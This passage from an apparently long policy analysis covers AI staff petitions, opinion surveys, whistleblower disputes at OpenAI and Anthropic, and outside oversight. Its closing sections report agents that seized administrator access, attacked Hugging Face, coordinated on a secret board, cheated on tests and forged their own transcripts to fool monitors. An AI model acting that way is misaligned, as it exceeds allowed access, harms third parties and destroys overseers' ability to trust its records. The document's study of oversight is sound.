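- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worries that many proposals for a pause would leave AI in the hands of a few people.

The signatories also differ on who should be in charge. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing these tools voluntarily before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that the risks are too serious to leave to voluntary commitments and called for binding regulation now. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants companies to disclose more about how they train models and use them internally, because voters and officials can't make decisions about things they don't know about. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, signed even though he is wary of regulatory capture and of what governments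 might do with the technology.

### How many of the staff signed

Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared the first evening's signatures with LinkedIn's employee counts for three companies. He counted 546 signatures from Anthropic's 5,567 employees (9.8%), 350 from OpenAI's 10,473 (3.3%) and 199 from Google DeepMind's 10,219 (1.9%). In total, 1,095 of 26,259 employees had signed, or about 4%.

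The percentage depends heavily on who counts as staff. Glass.ai's estimate in Mint was just over 11,000 employees, including those at xAI, which would make the same 1,095 signatures about 10%. The petition kept growing, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later recorded 1,324 signatures. A total of 1,386 would be 8% to 10% of frontier staff only if there were about 14,000 to 17,000 of them, far fewer than Trask found at three companies. The Google figure also has a problem, because the signers include people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, but Trask seems to have divided by DeepMind's staff alone.

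Even a perfect headcount would not show what the other employees think. Some never saw the petition. Others may have agreed with it but feared their manager's reaction, and still others may have found it too weak or opposed it. On Trask's figures, support at the three companies could be anywhere from 4% to nearly 100%. Unlike the 546 volunteers, a random sample of 400 Anthropic employees would measure support there to within about five percentage points, if all of them replied.

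Employers' attitudes also affect who signs. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed the petition, so their employees took little risk by joining. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Mark Zuckerberg published an argument against this kind of approach on the same day, according to *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Meta employees who signed were contradicting their chief executive, so the 62 signatures there are better evidence of personal conviction than the same number at Anthropic.

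The petition shows that concern extends beyond a few dissidents to the leaders of several companies. But it is much weaker evidence that staff would resist their leaders, because staff at Anthropic were agreeing with theirs.

### Whether the petition serves the leading firms

Zuckerberg argued that spreading fear of an AI apocalypse and centralising regulation was the more dangerous course. Huxiu reports that some academics and people in the industry went further and suspected the leading firms of trying to use regulation to change the rules because they were losing their advantage.

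The suspicion is reasonable as far as incentives go. In Gan's model, a common limit on speed benefits the companies as a group. Anthropic had also recently called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, according to Willison. A company may use distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers, to catch up with a rival cheaply.

Whether a pacing agreement would protect the leaders depends on its design. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If both have to halve their speed, the second will need a year to reach the point where the first is now, so the gap in time doubles. If the agreement instead sets a ceiling on capability and the leader has already reached it, the second company catches up in six months. The petition does not specify either design, so it is not a request for a rule that favours the leaders, although they could later lobby for one.

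The Decoder also reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the petition. Less than three months later, Encode's Nathan Calvin was one of the sharpest critics of Anthropic's draft bill, so his group is unlikely to have been simply working for the company. The better test of the companies' motives is whether they go on to support a version of pacing that would make them give up their lead.

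### What experts think

In 2023, researchers at GovAI asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society which safety practices developers should follow, and 51 (55%) responded. The resulting paper, *Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices*, used "AGI labs" to mean mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but also companies such as Microsoft and Meta that do similar research.

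The respondents rated 50 practices. For each of five, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that labs should follow it: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, having third parties audit models, restricting how people can use models, and red-teaming. On average, respondents from the labs agreed with the practices more than those from universities and civil society did.

Agreement in a survey is weak evidence that the companies can be trusted, because it does not commit them to anything. GovAI did not ask how long a lab should delay a profitable model to complete an audit, or who should choose the auditor. It also chose the experts itself, so they do not represent AI researchers in general, and the lab employees among them did not necessarily control their companies' decisions. Outside audits had near-unanimous support in 2023, yet in December 2026 the signatories of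 the White House accord were still settling a date to hire their auditors.

Surveys of wider groups of researchers seem to contradict each other about what worries them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, from graduate students to published authors, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read them.

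By contrast, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports concerns that nearly 4,000 researchers described in their own words. Most wrote about everyday problems with how people use AI, and few about extinction. Even the most common topics were fairly rare. Malicious use, listed first in the table, appeared in only 10.6% of answers.

Much of the difference could come from how the questions were asked. When a survey names a catastrophe and asks whether it deserves attention, it is easy to say yes. When the question is open-ended, people tend to write about whatever they have been thinking about lately. Researchers could mention fraud in response to the open-ended question and agree in the other survey that catastrophic risks matter, without contradicting themselves. A company that wanted to neglect either kind of harm could cite one of the surveys as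 support.

Few surveys have asked researchers whom they trust to govern AI. One from autumn 2019 went to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 replied (17%). They put the most trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, but little in Facebook or national militaries. The survey predates ChatGPT, and OpenAI was then a much smaller company, so the ratings may have changed a great deal.

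### What the public thinks

Americans have become wary of AI, however pollsters word the question. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Among registered voters in an NBC News poll reported by Fortune (2026), 26% had a positive view of AI, 46% had a negative one, and the rest chose neither. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys with differently worded questions and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in each.

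Agreement across five surveys is reassuring because any one poll's result can depend on its wording and sample. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour and 41% against. A few months later, other pollsters asked a very similar question and estimated that 70% were in favour and 21% against. Opinion may have moved in between, since ChatGPT was spreading quickly, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on a single poll.

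The published margin of error does not cover this sort of difference. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a margin of 2.2 percentage points for a poll of 2,000 adults. This comes from a standard formula, 1.96 × √(0.25/2,000), which accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, not for leading questions or for people who ignored the text message inviting them to take part. In that poll, 64% said superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable or should never exist, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for a ban on such AI, so its results are worth checking against those of other pollsters. AP-NORC's figure on the pace of development is consistent with the institute's findings.

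Most people have also had little reason to study AI policy. The institute's summary describes Americans' knowledge and experience of AI as "broad, but not deep". Polls therefore measure first reactions better than considered preferences, which are the basis of one interpretation of the public interest. Citizens' panels try to measure those preferences by giving people time and evidence before they answer.

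### Trust in companies and in government

The Pew Research Center published the best comparison of experts and the public in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from a panel it recruits mainly by random sampling of home addresses. It also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. Both surveys date from the second half of 2024, so they don't reflect the incidents of 2026.

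| Pew's question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI is very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| The US government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

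The two groups are about 50 percentage points apart on what AI will do for people, but they mostly agree about oversight. Majorities of both groups worried that the government would regulate AI too little, lacked confidence in its ability to regulate, and lacked confidence in the companies.

People can consistently want more regulation from a government they distrust, because they may doubt that officials will do the job well and still prefer them to a company that no one oversees. But the figures don't show a mandate for either government or companies. Public distrust of government was only three points higher than distrust of companies, and the questions were not quite parallel, because one was about regulating AI and the other about building and using it.

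In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly. Experts at private companies were more trusting, though 39% of them also had little or no confidence. People in industry may know more about how carefully companies work, but they may also find it uncomfortable to distrust their employer, or have chosen the job because they trusted it.

In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts, more than chose the government or the companies.

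A survey experiment could separate trust in an institution from support for a particular rule by describing the same rule to everyone and randomly varying who enforces it, such as a federal agency, an industry body or an international organisation. Differences in support between the groups would show how much the enforcer matters. There is little evidence of this kind on frontier AI.

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various institutions to develop AI in the public's interest. Each person rated a random selection of the institutions. University researchers and the US military scored highest, with about half of respondents expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in each. Technology companies scored somewhat lower, and Facebook was last.

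The public had confidence in the military, while the AI researchers surveyed a year later trusted national militaries very little. The researchers might therefore have been a poor guide to what most Americans wanted in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But people can have confidence in the military without approving of fully autonomous weapons, and neither survey measured support for the Pentagon's demand about them.

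### Could staff speak for the public?

Many frontier employees and most Americans worry about how fast AI is moving, but they want different things. Most AP-NORC respondents thought it was already moving too fast. The petition's signers asked for tools that might slow it later, and some of them thought the current pace was acceptable. Staff who told their executives to pause in September were closer to the public's view, though nobody knows how many of their colleagues agreed.

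Their reasons may differ too. The petition is mainly about AI that speeds up its own development, which few people outside the industry have had reason to think about. In Pew's survey, the public was far less hopeful than experts about AI's effects on jobs and on their own lives. Someone who expects AI to take their job might not benefit from a safety agreement that let companies keep automating offices at the present rate. A slowdown that reassures a worried voter could also reduce the value of frontier employees' shares.

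The public did not choose the signers either, so Erman and Furendal's objection to AI companies, that nobody has authorised them to decide for others, applies equally to the companies' employees. The thousand signers have valuable knowledge, but they all come from one industry, and almost half of the first day's signatures came from one company. Some signers raised the same concern. Prakash Murugesan of Meta wrote that no single private entity should be trusted to set the guardrails, and wanted scientists, engineers and publicly accountable government leaders to decide them together.

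Employees are better placed to act as witnesses to what happens inside AI companies. Voters can say how much risk they would accept in exchange for cheaper medicine, but they cannot know that agents in a test are breaking the rules by accessing the internet. The OpenAI team that noticed this in late May 2026 could have told the public about it, whereas no opinion poll would have revealed it.

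## Case reports from staff who objected

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI and then criticised it could lose shares they had already earned. To keep the shares, departing staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, The Information reports. Their silence was therefore poor evidence that they had nothing to criticise.

### OpenAI in 2024

In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, suggested to Sam Altman that the company "pivot to safety" by putting more into safeguards and pushing out new products less aggressively. According to Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo later said that Altman had claimed to agree but that very little changed. Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. AIWI, which surveys AI staff, puts the shares he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

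Kokotajlo described his refusal on LessWrong, an online forum, and the news site Vox reported on the agreements. OpenAI soon backed down. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. The company told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, according to *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين* in the Egyptian newspaper Al-Wafd. It also released them from the agreement, unless the promise not to disparage was mutual. But a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. More than 500 former employees were under such agreements, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites.

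Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in the same month, and Leike made his complaint about computing power in public posts. In June, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. They called AI companies' staff "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", because governments oversee the companies so little. The letter made four requests:

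- Companies should stop using agreements that forbid criticism.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Companies should allow open criticism that protects trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important, according to the Czech site Cdr.cz's *Pracovníci AI požadují silnější ochranu oznamovatelů rizik*. OpenAI did not commit to any of the four requests in its statement.

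A whistleblower complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in July, accused OpenAI of preventing staff from warning the authorities and of making them give up their right to a federal reward, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands*. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from talking to regulators, but it published its whistleblowing policy that October, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

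The objections to OpenAI's contracts worked partly because outsiders could read the contracts and OpenAI could change them without giving up much. Kokotajlo's original request would have required the company to give up far more, and he could not show the public what he had seen.

Other staff warned OpenAI that it was protecting its secrets badly. Five people told Reuters that such warnings had reached executives and the board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026). One complaint was that too many employees could read technical details of projects they did not work on. OpenAI answered that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems. According to one source, it moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, but by then the Hugging Face incident had given it another reason to do so.

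Leopold Aschenbrenner was among those who had raised security concerns. In 2023, he feared that the Chinese authorities could get hold of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

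Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the whole direction of AI development. He resigned on September 8, 2026, writing on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Hugging Face attack had added to his fear that models were improving faster than companies could learn to control them. "It was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped," he said in an interview that The Irish Times carried.

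Coxon mainly gave his judgement of the danger, which outsiders could not check the way they could check a contract. His resignation carried more weight because colleagues publicly agreed with him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote the same day that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind also spoke out under their own names that week.

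Coxon is hard to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee, because people whose careers are at stake say much the same. One Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. But these people read the same research and talk to each other, so their agreement does not independently confirm the risk.

Anthropic's most visible response came four days after the resignation, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly supported it. The timing suggests Coxon had some influence, though Amodei gave other reasons. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and urged staff who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying".

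### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been pressing the company from inside. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while solving a problem. People can read this text for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. Korbak and Balesni feared that new designs would let models reason for longer without writing out their reasoning. Jasmine Wang, the third, helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe.

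In August 2026, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt also worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which Korbak was the technical contact.

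On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

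The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their firings. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni says it accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

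On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. The table compares the letter and the reply, with details that each side gave to reporters.

| Subject | The researchers | OpenAI | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak about Astra | They were not the source and do not know who was | Its investigators suspected Greenblatt, according to Balesni | Who the source was |
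| Contact with outsiders | They stayed within their jobs, at a time when OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation | They broke "clear policies" more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluator | What they shared, and which rule they broke |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals | How much Signal counted |
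| Executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem | What the problem was |
| "Board-level memo" | Rumours accuse them over a memo, but OpenAI never raised it with them | There was a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" | Whether the memo is part of that breach |
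| Motive | Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext | The dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns | The investigation's findings |
| Future policy | OpenAI should admit outside auditors, keep models' reasoning readable and protect open debate | It agrees | What staff may share with outside researchers |

The two sides agree on the future policy and on some of the facts, including the use of Signal and Wang's access to the email account. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a clear rule and why OpenAI fired them. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

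OpenAI's written rules give its account some support. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January, lists unapproved communication channels and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as examples of misconduct. The company may still have failed to explain how those rules applied to someone whose job was to talk to METR. OpenAI also had good reason to worry about leaks. In October, the authorities arrested one of its engineers, whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room for executives. The company had previously tolerated blunt criticism from Korbak, who had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was happy that he could say so.

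Other evidence favours the researchers, who say that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled, which makes the accusation hard to answer. All three wanted more outside scrutiny or a slower pace, and the exit agreements are a reason to doubt what OpenAI says about how it treats critics. Mowshowitz thinks this record justifies scepticism but accepts that OpenAI could have legal and ethical reasons to withhold details.

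Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the researchers wrote to, could examine the investigation file and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets in it.

The effect on other staff may be the same whoever is right, because an employee who cannot tell what the three did wrong has reason to avoid outside researchers altogether. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, though he has an interest in saying so. Representative Greg Casar said OpenAI looked to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. But the three say they were doing their jobs, not reporting wrongdoing, so whistleblower protections may not cover them.

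OpenAI partly followed the letter's first recommendation in November, when it agreed to let four outside groups assess its models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes their access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The three researchers see it as a retreat from that promise, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI will also choose which employees one of the groups, Apollo Research, can speak to. An employee with a concern may therefore never meet the assessors.

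### What happened to whistleblowers elsewhere

There are too few cases to tell how often AI companies punish objectors, but other fields have a longer record. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases picked at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

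Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because the record was unclear in some cases. Employers unjustly fired 20% to 30% of them, and 13% to 23% received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%. Half made their first report inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it. At least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons.

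These people are unusual because they became famous and somebody eventually listened to them. Suppose staff make 100 internal reports, and managers quietly fix 90 of the problems and punish the other ten people. If only those ten go public, every whistleblower on a list of well-known cases will have faced retaliation, although the true rate was 10%. Such lists also leave out people whom retaliation silenced, so they could instead understate the rate. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their cases' fame and success are limitations. In a sample of 30, chance alone could also move a result near 60% by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

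The share who first reported internally is probably an underestimate for the same reason, since people seldom become well known for reporting a problem that managers then fix. According to 2021 figures in AIWI's *AI Companies*, about three-quarters of the people who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to resolve the matter internally.

AIWI's collection of technology cases has a similar bias. All six of its named whistleblowers tried internal channels first, and some change at the company followed in every case. But AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, so the collection does not show that speaking up usually works. Whistleblowers can also succeed and still end up worse off. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains out of work.

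### Company whistleblowing policies

OpenAI's January 2026 policy on raising concerns is the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Staff can report anonymously. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. After some investigations, including those into retaliation, it may follow up with the person who made the report to check that nobody has punished them. AIWI found that the new version fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations.

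OpenAI's policy treats concerns about AI safety differently from reports of misconduct. When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but the policy says this review is not a formal investigation. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release could therefore be told only that the right people had considered the matter.

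OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith to a regulator, the police or Congress. It makes no such promise about reports to METR or a newspaper, although it notes in an appendix that European law sometimes protects public disclosure. So the policy falls short of the last request in the "Right to Warn" letter.

AIWI also doubts that staff could enforce the promise in court. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. The policy offers no way to appeal the outcome and does not specify how independent the compliance team is from the company's lawyers and executives.

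Anthropic has published a policy too. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments when AIWI compared them. None of the six companies had released figures on how many reports it received or what happened to the people who made them. Without such figures, outsiders cannot distinguish a company with few problems from one where staff are afraid to report them. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", and these would be hard to prove under any policy.

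Staff who talk anonymously to journalists may still be identified. In February 2026, insiders revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories with those records and work out who had access to the leaked information.

### How much power staff have

Some staff have changed company policy without leaving or losing their jobs. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi (*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, 2026) that they had helped turn the company away from resisting regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's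 attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

OpenAI says it adopted its new positions because its technology is advancing rapidly. Public anger may also have played a part, because executives who expect some regulation anyway have good reason to help write it. The cancelled donation is the clearest sign of staff influence, since the researchers' objection was specific and public. But cancelling it also saved Brockman money, and a company gives up less by backing a bill than by delaying a product.

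Researchers have leverage because very few people can do their work. AI companies have offered the most sought-after ones pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If such a person leaves, the company may lose months of progress to a rival. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

Equity limits employees' leverage. Companies usually grant shares that vest over several years, and an employee who leaves or is fired normally loses any unvested shares. As a hypothetical example, if speaking out added a 10% chance of dismissal, an employee with $5 million in unvested shares would face an expected loss of $500,000. A star researcher can ignore that loss if a competitor would replace the shares, but a less famous colleague may not be able to, especially if other companies see a critic as a risk.

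Equity also affects what staff will demand together. Their threat to leave in 2023, which brought Altman back, protected the value of their shares. Threatening to leave unless the company delayed a profitable model would put that value at risk.

Staff are also safer from dismissal when many of them object. According to the letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition on pacing. The company could not fire that many without damaging its research, but it could manage without three, even though two of them had been lead authors on one of the best-known papers on monitoring AI.

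## Outside checks on developers compared

Employees can warn outsiders about a developer, but they may lose their jobs and cannot order the company to stop. Other checks could do more, from laws that make developers publish information to an international limit on AI training. They differ in who appoints and pays the checker, what the checker can see and stop, and how much delay or lost benefit it causes.

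### Disclosure and whistleblower laws

California's Senate Bill 53, most of which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law on frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Besides its safety framework, a large developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects staff who work on these risks if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, but not if they warn METR or a newspaper.

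New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It has similar rules on frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law requires developers to let outsiders test their models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by Governor Newsom's expert group, had recommended a "trust but verify" policy that included outside evaluation as well as disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection. At that time, legislators in Illinois and New York were considering annual third-party audits, but New York left them out of its final law. The 2026 California bill on independent audits was meant to fill this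 gap, while that year's Illinois bill was mainly about transparency.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and restrict or recall it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

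Enforcement has barely begun. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026), a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking California's Senate Bill 53 by not following its own framework for its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, the state's reported claims rested on older laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance. That may be because Senate Bill 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these.

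Developers object that disclosure gives away their secrets. In a lawsuit against a different California law, which requires companies to describe their training data, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). For safety information, a reasonable answer is to let companies remove trade secrets from what they publish and have officials receive more detail in confidence. Senate Bill 53 partly adopts this approach. The laws also cause little delay, because developers do not need permission to release a model.

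But a company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed. TNW reports that in August 2026, two researchers without inside access found two months of activity by AI agents on a public wiki. The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was circumstantial. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after outsiders found them. Published tests may also give a misleading picture of what happens inside a company. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that developers had run internal models without the safeguards they use on public versions (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

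### What METR and Redwood found at OpenAI

On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in which it called OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour reassuring, partly because of incidents that OpenAI had told it about. On the same day, agents at OpenAI gained full administrator access to Artifactory, an internal system from which they downloaded software. Less than three weeks later, they attacked Hugging Face. METR had noticed that the model cheated and hid its misbehaviour, but it could judge OpenAI's monitoring only from what the company showed it.

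After the attack, two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the terms. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free computing power to analyse the records. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the terms.

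The three investigators read or searched about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to help review it. These copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators could not rule out that some of the copies had deliberately misled them.

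The investigators still learned that about 1,200 agents had used a secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked. They believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

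The same mistaken belief led agents to research how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful forgeries, in which the command shown was not the one the agent ran. This matters beyond the one incident because companies rely mainly on transcripts to monitor agents. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, drawing partly on the investigators' work, so it is hard to know how much the company would have disclosed without them.

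OpenAI also gave the investigators more access than the original terms provided. The first visit lasted two days, and the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set.

The investigators stood by their findings but admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected judgement calls in drafting and editing. This is a mild form of capture, and it can happen even when the company pays no fee. METR has other funding, including about $71 million in commitments raised in six months, but it still needs OpenAI's permission to investigate inside the company.

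The remedy is to give investigators a legal right of access. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, can demand evidence. The manufacturer supplies experts but does not choose the board's questions or edit its findings. A similar agency for AI would need staff who understand frontier models, and METR's work suggests a few such people can learn a lot in less than a week.

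### Did OpenAI deliver the access it promised?

Sam Altman promised employee-level access on September 12. In November, OpenAI agreed to admit Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and other material, depending on what each assessment needs. This is more access than most evaluators have had.

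The limits are in the scope and the rules on speaking to people. Zvi Mowshowitz collects the terms:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice.
- METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
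- Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training.

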